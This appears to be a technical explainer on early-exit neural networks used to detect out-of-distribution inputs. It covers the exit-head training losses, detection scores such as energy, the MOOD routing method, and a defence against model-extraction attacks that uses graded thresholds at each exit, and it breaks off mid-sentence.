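# Early-exit classifiers for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and whether different thresholds at each exit resist adaptive attacks

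## What an early-exit classifier is and what it is asked to detect

An early-exit classifier is a neural network that can return an answer before all of its layers have run. Small extra classifiers sit at intermediate points of the network, and computation stops at the first one whose answer looks certain enough. Engineers developed the design to save time and energy. It has since also been used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, because the exit an input takes, or the score it gets there, gives some indication of whether the input resembles the training data. In *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*, Luan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this to defend against people who copy a commercial model by sending it queries. They argued that a different stopping threshold at each exit makes the defence harder to get around.

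### How an image reaches an exit

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs used in many experiments on early exits, has ten classes such as cat, dog and ship. A network that sorts these photographs receives each one as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. The first layer computes a new set of numbers from these, and each later layer computes another set from the previous layer's output. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020), in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, write this as $h_i = f_i(h_{i-1})$, where $f_i$ is the $i$-th layer and $h_i$ its output. The outputs of early layers tend to track simple features such as edges, while those of later layers track more complex ones such as faces.

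The last layer outputs one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$. A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With only three classes, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and ship become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Confidence here means only the largest probability, 0.84, and a network with that confidence may be right much less often than 84% of the time.

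An exit head is a small classifier, usually of one or two layers, that takes the intermediate numbers $h_i$ and produces class probabilities of its own. The original network underneath is the backbone. Each head therefore has its own confidence, and the basic stopping rule compares it with a threshold $r_i$ for that exit:

$$\text{stop at the first exit } i \text{ where } \max_c p_{i,c} \ge r_i$$

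Suppose a network has four exit heads, numbered from the input, followed by the original final classifier. Given a photograph of a cat half hidden by a chair, the first head's top class is dog, with a probability of 0.62. The second head gives cat 0.91, and the third gives cat 0.95. With a uniform threshold of 0.90, the image leaves at the second exit. With graded thresholds of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, it leaves at the third, because 0.91 is below the second threshold. The answer is "cat" in both cases, but the image exits later and uses more computation with the graded thresholds. Over a set of images, such differences change the exit distribution, which is the share of images that leave at each exit.

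*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a single threshold for all exits as the most common arrangement. A higher threshold generally improves accuracy but requires more computation.

### A design for saving computation

Before early exits, designers of some networks added classifiers at intermediate layers to help with training, then discarded them. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017), first presented at a conference in 2016, kept these classifiers for use after training. It measures certainty by the entropy of an exit's class probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. An input leaves at the first exit where this entropy is below the exit's threshold, and the last exit classifies every input that reaches it.

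How much time early exits save depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 94% of test images left at the first exit of a small network, which ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, only 41% of images left a 110-layer network at the first exit, and 45% went all the way to the end. That network still ran 1.9 times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. It already used different thresholds, 0.3 at the first exit and 0.2 at the second. Teerapittayanon and colleagues chose these values for speed and accuracy, without considering attackers.

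Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, gave a fuller account of why early exits work. They added six heads to standard image networks and found that a network often has the right answer long before its last layer. They called this wasted computation overthinking. In one network with 59% accuracy on a 200-class task, the first head was right on 24% of the test images. An ideal stopping rule would need to know which answers are right, so they used confidence instead, with one threshold for all exits. If no prediction cleared the threshold, their system returned the most confident one. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes), this cut average computation by more than half without hurting accuracy. The images that the first head got right looked typical of their class, while those that needed later heads showed the subject partly covered or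 at an odd distance.

In the original design, an early exit indicates that an input is easy and typical. Early exits are still used mainly for efficiency. *ExitLUT* (2026) applies the idea to reprogrammable chips, and Kubaty and colleagues note that it has spread to language and reasoning models.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can only answer with the classes it knows. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs works as if nothing else existed. In-distribution (ID) inputs resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. For the cat-and-dog model, a new photograph of a spaniel is ID and a photograph of a truck is OOD.

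Researchers disagree about whether a blurred photograph of a spaniel counts as OOD. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count both new classes and changed appearance as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) counts only new classes, on the ground that a classifier should be able to handle a bad photograph of a class it was trained on. Detection results based on these two definitions are not directly comparable. *COOkeD* also separates near-OOD inputs, which belong to a new class but look much like the training images, from far-OOD inputs, which belong to a new class, look different and are easier to detect.

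Unfamiliar inputs often produce high confidence, partly because the softmax formula depends only on the gaps between logits. If a cat-or-dog classifier gives a truck logits of 3.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, it outputs "cat" with a confidence of 0.95. Logits of −10 and −13 give exactly the same confidence, although both are very low. The formula can't output "neither", because it divides all the probability between cat and dog. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an average confidence of 91% for a digit classifier that was fed random noise.

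Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for ReLU networks, a very common type whose layers replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is a patchwork of linear functions. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Beyond some point the input stays within a single patch, and there the gap between two logits is

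$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where the vectors $v$ and the constants $a$ belong to that patch. For almost every starting input the gap between the top class and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the confidence approaches 1. A detector that looks only at the final confidence cannot catch such inputs. The proof does not carry over directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and nobody can scale a photograph without limit. It does rule out the hope that distance from the training data lowers confidence by itself.

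Karmacharya and colleagues compared layers of an image model and found that corrupted photographs and pictures of plain textures were easier to detect at intermediate layers than at the last one. The last layer did best on other OOD sets, so checking intermediate layers can help but doesn't replace checking the last one.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives every input a score and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the score is confidence, low values are treated as suspicious, and the test set contains twenty ID images and four OOD images. Eighteen of the ID images score above 0.90, and the other two score 0.75 and 0.55. The OOD images score 0.85, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40.

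Suppose the detector flags every image that scores below 0.75. It flags one ID image in twenty, so the false-alarm rate, the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD, is 5%. It misses one of the four OOD images, which scores 0.85. Since this threshold accepts exactly 95% of the ID images, the share of OOD images it accepts, 25%, is the FPR95. A stricter threshold of 0.90 would catch all four OOD images but double the false-alarm rate to 10%.

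AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input looks more unfamiliar than a random ID input, with ties counting half. The example has 80 such pairs. The detector ranks all 72 pairs correctly for the eighteen high-scoring ID images, three of four for the image at 0.75, and two of four for the image at 0.55. That makes 77 of 80, an AUROC of 0.96, where guessing would give 0.5. The detector still misses a quarter of the OOD images at the 95% setting, so both numbers are useful. Detection can also work when the classifier is highly confident on OOD inputs. On the noise that drew 91% average confidence, Hendrycks and Gimpel still measured an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

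FPR95 values can't be compared directly between papers that define it differently. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the definition above, with ID inputs as the positive class. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reverses the classes, so the threshold catches 95% of the shifted inputs and the error rate is the share of ID inputs that are also flagged. For the same detector on the toy data, the reversed definition gives 10% instead of 25%.

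### What to do with a suspect input

If an input looks unfamiliar, the system can reject it by returning "I do not know" or handing the case to a person. This suits medicine, where a doctor can check a flagged scan, but every false alarm takes up someone's time.

The system can also pass the input deeper. The ordinary stopping rule does this without a detector, since an input with low confidence at one exit moves on to the next. More layers may help with a difficult image of a cat, but they are unlikely to help with a truck if the only classes are cat and dog. Kubaty and colleagues call an input "futile" when no exit can classify it correctly, and they argue for stopping such inputs early because the remaining computation would not help. Passing deeper also fails when the model is confident but wrong. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) uses the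 term "fake confidence" for cases where a model confidently assigns a wrong class to an input outside its scope.

Luan and colleagues instead answer the suspect input from a shallow exit. The head there uses only crude features, so its answer looks ordinary but is probably poor. They train the heads so that OOD inputs reach high confidence early and ID inputs reach it late. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes the usual remedy for overconfidence, which is to train a network towards low confidence on stand-in OOD samples. At the shallow exits, Luan and colleagues do nearly the reverse. An early exit in their network therefore marks an unfamiliar input rather than an easy one, and any score built on exits has to account for which kind of network produced it.

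Returning a bad answer without warning is a strange way to treat an honest user who submits an unusual photograph. It makes more sense against someone trying to steal the model.

Model extraction means training a copy, the clone model, on the outputs of someone else's model, the victim model. The attacker sends many inputs through the victim's public interface, records the outputs, and trains the clone to reproduce them. With soft-label access the attacker sees all the class probabilities, and with hard-label access only the top class. Luan and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker's queries are OOD, since owners usually keep their training data private. The defence can then treat an unfamiliar query as a rough sign of theft, although it cannot identify who sent it.

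In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and targets its weak points. A defence that stops only attackers who are unaware of it offers little protection once its method is public.

Luan and colleagues set thresholds of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 by default for most of their image tasks. They say that using different values pushes the exit distributions of ID and OOD inputs further apart. They also argue that it should make the classifier harder to attack, because an attacker must guess the right value for every exit at once instead of a single shared value. The security argument holds only if attackers need to know the thresholds and cannot easily learn them.

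## Attaching and training the exit heads

Anyone who turns an ordinary classifier into an early-exit network must choose where to attach the exit heads, how large to make them, whether to keep training the backbone, and whether to include OOD images in training. Luan and colleagues made conventional choices about the heads and the backbone, but their training on OOD images is unusual and reverses what an early exit normally means.

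### Placing and sizing the heads

Their network for CIFAR-10 is a ResNet-34, a widely used 34-layer image network whose layers fall into four large groups. They put a head after each group, which gives four heads in addition to the original final classifier. The groups output 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, where a channel is a grid of numbers that tracks one feature across the image. Each head has a layer of 100 units followed by a layer with one output per class. With ten classes, the first head has

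$$64 \times 100 + 100 + 100 \times 10 + 10 = 7{,}510$$

parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The fourth has 52,310, and all four together have 100,440. That adds 0.47% to the size of the backbone.

The heads stay this small only because pooling first reduces each channel to a single number, presumably its average. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) describes this kind of pooling, followed by a small classifier, as the usual design. Kaya and colleagues found that heads without pooling made some networks up to 18 times as large, while reducing each channel to a 4 by 4 grid made them at most three times as large. LeNet-5, a small digit network, has the same problem to a lesser degree. Luan and colleagues gave its first head all 1,176 numbers from the layer below, and its three single-layer heads together add 27% to the network's 61,000 parameters.

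Heads can also go at fixed shares of the total computation. Kaya and colleagues put six at about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%. Scardapane and colleagues point out that the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with depth. Designers of large networks therefore rely on rules like this or on a step-by-step search that may miss the best arrangement.

Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, measured how the placement and size of exit heads affect accuracy. They limited a 50-layer network to half of its full computation and tested it on images from 200 classes. With a frozen backbone, it reached 49.3% accuracy with a head after every block of layers and 39.9% with a head after every fifth block. When they trained the backbone along with the heads, the figures were 63.0% and 62.0%. Head size also mattered more with a frozen backbone. In a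 different network, limited to a quarter of its computation, replacing one-layer heads with large two-layer heads raised accuracy from 26.4% to 34.0% with a frozen backbone, but only from 44.0% to 44.6% when the backbone was trained too. A frozen backbone's features were not trained for the exit heads, so the heads' own capacity matters more. These experiments measured accuracy on familiar images, and the best arrangement for separating ID from OOD inputs could be different.

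### Freezing the backbone

The most common way to train an early-exit network is to add up the losses of all the classifiers, where a loss is a number that training tries to lower:

$$L = L_{\text{final}} + \sum_i w_i L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss at head $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Training then adjusts the backbone to suit every head at once. The alternative is to train the backbone first, freeze it, and then train only the heads.

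Freezing the backbone makes the shallow heads less accurate. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, Kubaty and colleagues report 52.6% accuracy at a quarter of the full computation with a frozen backbone, against 62.8% when they trained everything together. At full computation the gap was less than half a percentage point. Training the backbone alone and then continuing with the backbone and heads together worked best overall, with 62.2% accuracy at a quarter of the computation and 75.9% at full computation.

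Luan and colleagues still froze the backbone, which leaves the original classifier's behaviour unchanged. Training the heads also takes little compute. They used 10 passes over the data, which took 66 seconds for CIFAR-10 and six to seven hours for a large transformer network. Weak shallow heads are also less of a drawback in this design because it is meant to give attackers what they call "non-semantic, misleading information" on their conference poster. However, honest users whose images happen to leave at a shallow exit also get the weak heads' predictions.

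### Why early exits are normally for easy images

Most early-exit networks are trained only on ID images. For an image of class $y$, training lowers the cross-entropy at each head, $-\log p_{i,y}$, where $p_{i,y}$ is the probability head $i$ assigns to $y$. This loss is 2.3 when the probability is 0.1 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. A ship photographed from the side on open water has simple cues that a shallow head can use, so the head quickly becomes confident on such images during training and they exit early. A half-hidden cat exits late because recognizing it requires features that only later layers compute.

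This loss does not constrain the heads' outputs on OOD inputs. For example, an OOD photograph of a blue wall might look enough like sky for the first head to classify it as "airplane" with high confidence, while an OOD photograph of a crowded street might fit no class and reach the final exit. An early exit in such a network therefore doesn't indicate that an input is unfamiliar. For the same reason, Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021), in *MOOD*, reject confidence as a way to choose the exit for OOD detection.

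Corrupted images of familiar classes also cause problems. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (2022) found that at least one exit could often classify a corrupted image correctly, but practical stopping rules often failed to select that exit. The exits' confidence did not match their accuracy, and their predictions were inconsistent with one another.

Each head is usually trained on every ID image, but in use a later head receives only the images that earlier heads passed on. *CalexNet* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2025) corrects this mismatch on a frozen backbone by weighting each training image by its estimated chance of reaching the head. If the first head's confidence is 0.95, the image gets a weight of 0.05 at the second head. If the second head's confidence is 0.60, the weight at the third is 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.02. The third head therefore learns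 mainly from difficult images. In the paper's experiments, however, most of the improvement came from training the heads on the backbone's full set of probabilities instead of its top class. Neither change exposes the heads to OOD inputs.

### How the losses reverse the exits

Luan and colleagues train their heads on ID and OOD images at the same time, with opposite aims. The part that acts most directly on the exits uses $H(p_i)$, the entropy of a head's probabilities, which Teerapittayanon and colleagues used as the stopping score in BranchyNet. With ten classes, it runs from 0 to 2.30, the value when every class has 0.1. They multiply it by a weight $\alpha$, 0.1 by default, and give it a sign that depends on the head and on the kind of image:

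| | Heads before the last | Last head |
|---|---|---|
| ID image | $-\alpha H$: favours spread-out probabilities | $+\alpha H$: favours one class |
| OOD image | $+\alpha H$: favours one class | $-\alpha H$: favours spread-out probabilities |

A three-class head that gives cat 0.84, dog 0.11 and ship 0.04 (rounded) has an entropy of 0.52, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities. For an ID image at the first head, the entropy term adds −0.052 to the loss, and would add −0.110 if the probabilities were equal. Training lowers the loss, so the term pushes the head towards uncertainty and the image towards later exits. For an OOD image, the values are +0.052 and +0.110, so the term pushes the head towards confidence and the image towards an early exit.

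The original final classifier comes after the fourth and last exit head. It belongs to the frozen backbone, so the loss cannot change it. An OOD input that gets past all four heads still receives this classifier's answer.

The rest of the loss rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a class $Y$ and features $Z$ it is the entropy of the class minus the entropy that remains once the features are known:

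$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, all equally common, so $H(Y)$ is 2.30. A feature that reveals only whether the image shows an animal or a vehicle leaves an average uncertainty of 1.63, so its mutual information with the class is 0.67.

The information bottleneck is the idea that good features keep what predicts the class and drop everything else about the input. Luan and colleagues apply it to ID images and turn it around for OOD images. Write $Z_i$ for the features at head $i$, and let $s_i$ be +1 at the last head and −1 at the others. The two losses are then

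$$L_{\text{ID}} = \sum_i \big[\, I(X;Z_i) - I(Z_i;Y) + \alpha s_i H(p_i) \,\big]$$

$$L_{\text{OOD}} = \sum_i \big[\, I(Z_i;Y) - I(X;Z_i) - \alpha s_i H(p_i) \,\big]$$

and training lowers their sum. Every sign in the second loss is the reverse of the first. Because the features depend on the image alone, $I(X;Z_i) - I(Z_i;Y)$ equals the information they hold about the image beyond its class. For ID images the loss penalises this surplus, such as the colour of the background behind a dog. For OOD images it rewards it, so that the features fill up with detail that doesn't help to predict a class.

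Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real images, because they require the full probability distribution of all possible inputs. Luan and colleagues therefore use a variational approximation, which replaces an unknown distribution with a simpler one. The head produces a mean and a spread for its features and draws a random sample from them. For an ID image, the approximate loss at each head is

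$$-\log p_{i,y} + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(Z_i \mid x)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \alpha s_i H(p_i)$$

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the features' distribution is from a fixed bell curve used for every image. Features that match this curve carry no information about the image, so the second part limits how much information the features can retain. For OOD images, Luan and colleagues reverse all the signs again.

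The approximation in that last step gives a lower bound on $I(Z_i;Y) - I(X;Z_i)$. Raising this bound is a sound way to make the quantity large for ID images. The aim for OOD images is to make the quantity small, and lowering a lower bound does not guarantee that. The OOD loss also has no minimum. Cutting the probability of the label from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 4.6, and cutting it to 0.00001 lowers it by another 4.6. The frozen backbone and the short training probably help here, since this loss can distort only the heads. It is also unclear how closely the trained heads follow the formula, because their published parameter counts exactly match two plain linear layers, with no parameters left for a learned spread.

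A generated image has no true class, so the OOD loss takes its label $y$ from the network's own first exit. If that label is "dog", the term $+\log p_{i,\text{dog}}$ pushes every head away from "dog". A training step applied directly to the logits would lower the one for "dog" and raise the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them rises most. The likely result is a confident prediction of some other class, even without the entropy term. The log-probability term has the same effect at the last head, where the entropy term counteracts it with a weight of only 0.1.

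### The opposite of outlier exposure

Outlier exposure is a standard way to use OOD images in training, and at the shallow heads it has the opposite aim. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the usual cross-entropy:

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p_c(x')$$

Here $x$ is an ID image, $x'$ an OOD image, $K$ the number of classes and $\lambda$ a weight, set to 0.5 for images. The added term is smallest when the classifier gives all classes equal probability on the OOD image. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and web photographs as training outliers, the AUROC of plain confidence rose from 0.893 to 0.978 on kinds of OOD images absent from training. At a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD images, the false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

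Later versions of outlier exposure also train for high entropy on outliers. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that giving every class equal probability ignores similarities between classes, since a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat. They instead train towards a softened version of the network's own prediction, which still has high entropy but gives the bus a higher probability of being a truck than a cat. On CIFAR-10 this lowered FPR95 by about 2.5 percentage points compared with plain outlier exposure.

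In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) trained a network's intermediate layers to give ID images low energy scores and OOD images high ones. On OOD sets that differ strongly from CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.849 at the final output of a normally trained network. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.3% to 78.2%, perhaps because the OOD images changed features that the classifier needed. Luan and colleagues avoid this drop in accuracy by freezing the backbone.

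After outlier exposure, low confidence suggests that an input is out of distribution. In Luan and colleagues' network, high confidence suggests this at a shallow head, and low confidence does so only at the last head. A standard detector at their first exit would therefore rank inputs backwards. If treating high confidence as suspicious gave an AUROC of 0.90 there, treating low confidence as suspicious would give 0.10. The operator knows which exit answered and can allow for this, but a customer who sees only the probabilities can't. A rule such as "send anything below 0.8 to a person" would let through the inputs that the network has learned to answer confidently and badly.

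The heads also have to learn the reversal from examples. If an OOD input is unlike anything in their OOD training data, a shallow head may respond to it much as it would in an ordinary early-exit network, and its confidence then can't safely be interpreted either way.

### Where the OOD images come from

Luan and colleagues generate most of their OOD images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They train the GAN on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. When Tiny ImageNet is the ID data, they use another dataset, such as SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Tiny ImageNet is a fairly demanding choice for CIFAR-10, since the benchmark that Guglielmo and Masana use lists it among the closest OOD sets. Using generated images may also make the defence look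 stronger than it is, because the attacks on CIFAR-10 use generated images too, and one of them starts from the same type of GAN.

Luan and colleagues trained three versions of a defended network for 200 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, each with a different source of OOD training images. The attacker queried the network with photographs of everyday objects. With soft-label access, the clone reached 73.4% accuracy without a defence, 59.7% when the OOD images came from the GAN, 56.0% when they came from Indoor67 (indoor scenes), and 55.5% when they came from SVHN (house numbers). With hard-label access, it reached 63.6% without a defence and between 48.7% and 50.0% with the three defended versions. House numbers have little in common with photographs of objects, yet they worked as well as indoor scenes, so the heads seem to have learned something more general than the appearance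 of one collection.

GAN-generated images worked slightly less well than real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues had likewise found that real, varied images trained a detector better than synthetic ones. When they made outliers by distorting images with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input.

*BootOOD* (2025) argues more generally that no collection of external outliers covers everything a system will meet, and that near-OOD inputs are especially hard to represent. It builds artificial OOD features from the ID data instead. Three sources and one set of attack queries are not enough to dismiss that objection for the exit heads, particularly since none of the sources was chosen to resemble the ID classes closely.

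Whether to use OOD images at all matters far more than which ones. Luan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, and also varied the entropy weight $\alpha$ and the weight $\tau$ of the whole OOD loss relative to the ID loss. Lower clone accuracy means a better defence:

| Training | Clone accuracy | Victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.36% | 94.91% |
| Exit heads without the OOD loss | 78.90% | 94.79% |
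| With the OOD loss, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 52.88% | 94.34% |
| With the OOD loss, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | 58.71% | 95.12% |
| With the OOD loss, $\tau$ = 0.8 | 58.24% | 94.79% |
| With the OOD loss, $\tau$ = 1.2 | 56.31% | 94.78% |

Adding exit heads without the OOD loss lowered clone accuracy by 8 points, and adding the OOD loss lowered it by another 26. A design trained only on in-distribution data would therefore lose most of the protection in this test.

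Luan and colleagues describe the effect of the weights as small, and it is small compared with 26 points. But the default values gave the best defence in both comparisons, by 2 to 6 points, so the main results come from a favourable setting. The default setting appears in two of their tables, with clone accuracies of 52.88% and 53.91%, so differences of about a point are clearly noise.

The comparison removes the whole OOD loss, so it doesn't show which part of the loss is responsible for its effect. Doubling the entropy weight should make more OOD queries exit early, yet it made the defence worse. Perhaps the push away from the first exit's label matters more than the entropy term, whose signs alternate. Training with the OOD loss and $\alpha$ set to zero would test this directly.

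## Choosing the score and the route

To detect unfamiliar inputs at the exit heads, a designer must choose what to measure at an exit (the score) and which exit handles each input (the route). Luan and colleagues use confidence for both. Most other early-exit detectors use a different score, and MOOD, one of the first, selects the exit without using the network's output.

### What an exit can measure

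Three common scores come directly from an exit head's logits. Confidence, $\max_c p_c$, and entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, both use the softmax probabilities, while energy skips the softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Familiar images tend to have large logits and therefore very negative energy. Detectors usually reverse the sign, so that a higher score means a more familiar image. Here are the three scores for the cat, dog and ship logits used earlier, and for the same logits lowered by 3:

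| Score | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 1, −1, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Negative energy | 4.17 | 1.17 |

Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The two pairs of logits that both gave the cat-or-dog classifier a confidence of 0.95 have negative energies of 3.55 and −9.95.

Lin and colleagues justify energy by treating it as a measure of how probable the image itself is:

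$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total of $e^{-E}$ over all possible images. This is a loose justification, because adding the same amount to all of an image's logits leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. Ordinary training therefore doesn't force the level of the logits to follow the probability of the image. The better argument for energy is that it often works in experiments.

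Distance to stored features doesn't use logits. The system stores the features that an exit computed for the training images and measures how far a new image lies from its $k$-th closest neighbour among them:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Suppose an exit has only two features and the stored values are (3, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1). An image at (3, 1) lies at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from them, so with $k = 2$ its score is 2. An image at (9, 1) has a score of 8, so it looks much less familiar. This score needs no class labels, but the system has to store the features and search them.

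### Making energy comparable between exits

MOOD uses energy as its score on MSDNet, an image network designed for early exits. Lin and colleagues gave the network five exits and trained it on ID images only. They found that the same ID images had quite different energy levels at different exits. In their derivation, this happens because each exit has its own constant $Z$.

Suppose that ID images have an average negative energy of 6 at the first exit and 12 at the fifth. A score of 8 is then high at the first exit and low at the fifth. The adjusted energy subtracts each exit's own ID average:

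$$E_{\text{adj},i}(x) = -E_i(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{ID}}\left[-E_i\right]$$

The score of 8 becomes +2 at the first exit and −4 at the fifth. MOOD can then use one threshold at every exit, set so that 95% of in-distribution images score above it.

Whether thresholds are uniform or graded therefore depends partly on the scale used for the scores. In the example, a uniform threshold of −3 on the adjusted scores is the same as thresholds of 3 at the first exit and 9 at the fifth on the original scores.

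The adjustment aligns the average scores across exits but not their spreads. If the ID scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 at the first exit and 3 at the fifth, an adjusted threshold of −2 flags about 2% of ID images at the first exit and 25% at the fifth. Lin and colleagues also suggest estimating the averages on the ID test images, although using separate images would be a cleaner test.

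### Choosing the exit by file size

To choose the exit, MOOD compresses the image as a PNG file, a format that loses no detail. Plain images compress to small files and busy ones to large files. With $L(x)$ as the file size, $L_{\max}$ as the largest size among the ID images and $k$ exits, the exit is

$$I(x) = \min\left(\left\lceil k\,\frac{L(x)}{L_{\max}} \right\rceil, k\right)$$

where the brackets round up. MNIST digits average 456 bytes, SVHN house numbers 1,736, CIFAR-100 photographs 2,247, and a scaled-down version of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, 2,695. If the largest ID image took 3,000 bytes, images of these sizes would go to exits 1, 3, 4 and 5. Compression takes less than half a millisecond, compared with about 20 milliseconds for the network.

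The same rule applies to in-distribution (ID) images. If the adjusted energy at the chosen exit is above the threshold, the head at that exit also predicts the image's class.

Lin and colleagues compared this route with sending every image to the same exit. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the averages over ten OOD collections were:

| Exit used | Operations (millions) | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
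|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0.777 | 70.8% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 52 | 0.831 | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 69 | 0.847 | 57.8% | 74.3% |
| 4 | 88 | 0.853 | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 105 | 0.845 | 59.2% | 75.4% |
| MOOD | 79 | 0.851 | 57.1% | 75.3% |

Lin and colleagues report that MOOD uses 22% less computation on average than the last exit, although the figures in their table work out to 24%. The saving reached 71% on the simplest images, and detection was slightly better than at the last exit. However, sending every input to the fourth exit detects just as well as MOOD and uses only 11% more computation. With MOOD, an operator doesn't have to know in advance that the fourth exit is the best one.

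With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the comparison is less favourable to MOOD. The third exit alone had a higher average AUROC (0.925 against 0.913), but MOOD had a lower FPR95 (28.3% against 31.0%).

The route is based on the idea that simple OOD images are best detected at early exits and complex ones at later exits. The results for individual collections only partly support this. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, MOOD had an FPR95 of 16.6% on handwritten Japanese characters, while the best single exit had 26.8%. On MNIST digits, which are even simpler, MOOD's FPR95 was 57.7%, while the third exit alone had 24.9%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the two collections with the largest files were easiest to detect at the second exit, where FPR95 was about 24%. MOOD sent many of those images to later exits, and its FPR95 on the two collections was 36% to 39%.

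MOOD exceeded the best single exit on several datasets, although Lin and colleagues describe that exit as an upper limit for MOOD. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, MOOD reached an AUROC of 0.998 on MNIST, compared with 0.990 at the best single exit. This can happen because the digits mostly get their scores at a shallow exit and the ID photographs at deeper ones. The AUROC then compares scores from different heads, so the route can help separate the digits from the photographs.

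Switching from confidence to energy lowered FPR95 more than adjusting the energy score did. Lin and colleagues kept the file-size route on CIFAR-100 and changed only the score. FPR95 was 73.4% with confidence, 60.4% with plain energy and 57.1% with adjusted energy. ODIN, a version of confidence that softens the softmax and slightly alters the image before scoring it, reached 56.9% but needs tuning.

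### Testing other routes

Lin and colleagues also tried a greedy route, which is closer to an ordinary early-exit rule. It checks the exits in order and flags the image as OOD at the first one where the adjusted energy falls below that exit's own threshold. They set each threshold to accept 95% of ID images. For comparison, they also picked exits at random:

| Route | Operations (millions) | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
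|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 79 | 0.851 | 57.1% | 75.3% |
| Greedy | 69 | 0.840 | 66.4% | 73.8% |
| Random | 69 | 0.830 | 60.8% | 73.0% |

The greedy route missed more OOD images at the 95% setting than did random choice, although its AUROC was higher. Lin and colleagues explain that the network saw no OOD images in training, so thresholds set on ID images are a poor guide to the best exit for an OOD image. Checking every exit also gives each ID image several chances to trigger a false alarm.

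The greedy result is hard to interpret because the figures don't quite fit the published algorithm. That algorithm accepts an image only after the last exit, so accuracy on the accepted ID images should be about the same as at the last exit, which was 75.4%. The table shows lower accuracy and less computation, which suggests that many images stopped earlier in the version Lin and colleagues ran.

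Their explanation also applies less to Luan and colleagues' network, whose heads are trained on OOD images. A confidence route could work there even if it fails on an ordinary network. MOOD doesn't test such heads, so it gives no evidence either way.

### A detector at every layer

MOOD relies on one exit for each image. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, attach a detector to many layers and use the most suspicious score. Each detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the ID features without seeing any OOD images. At layer $\ell$ its score is

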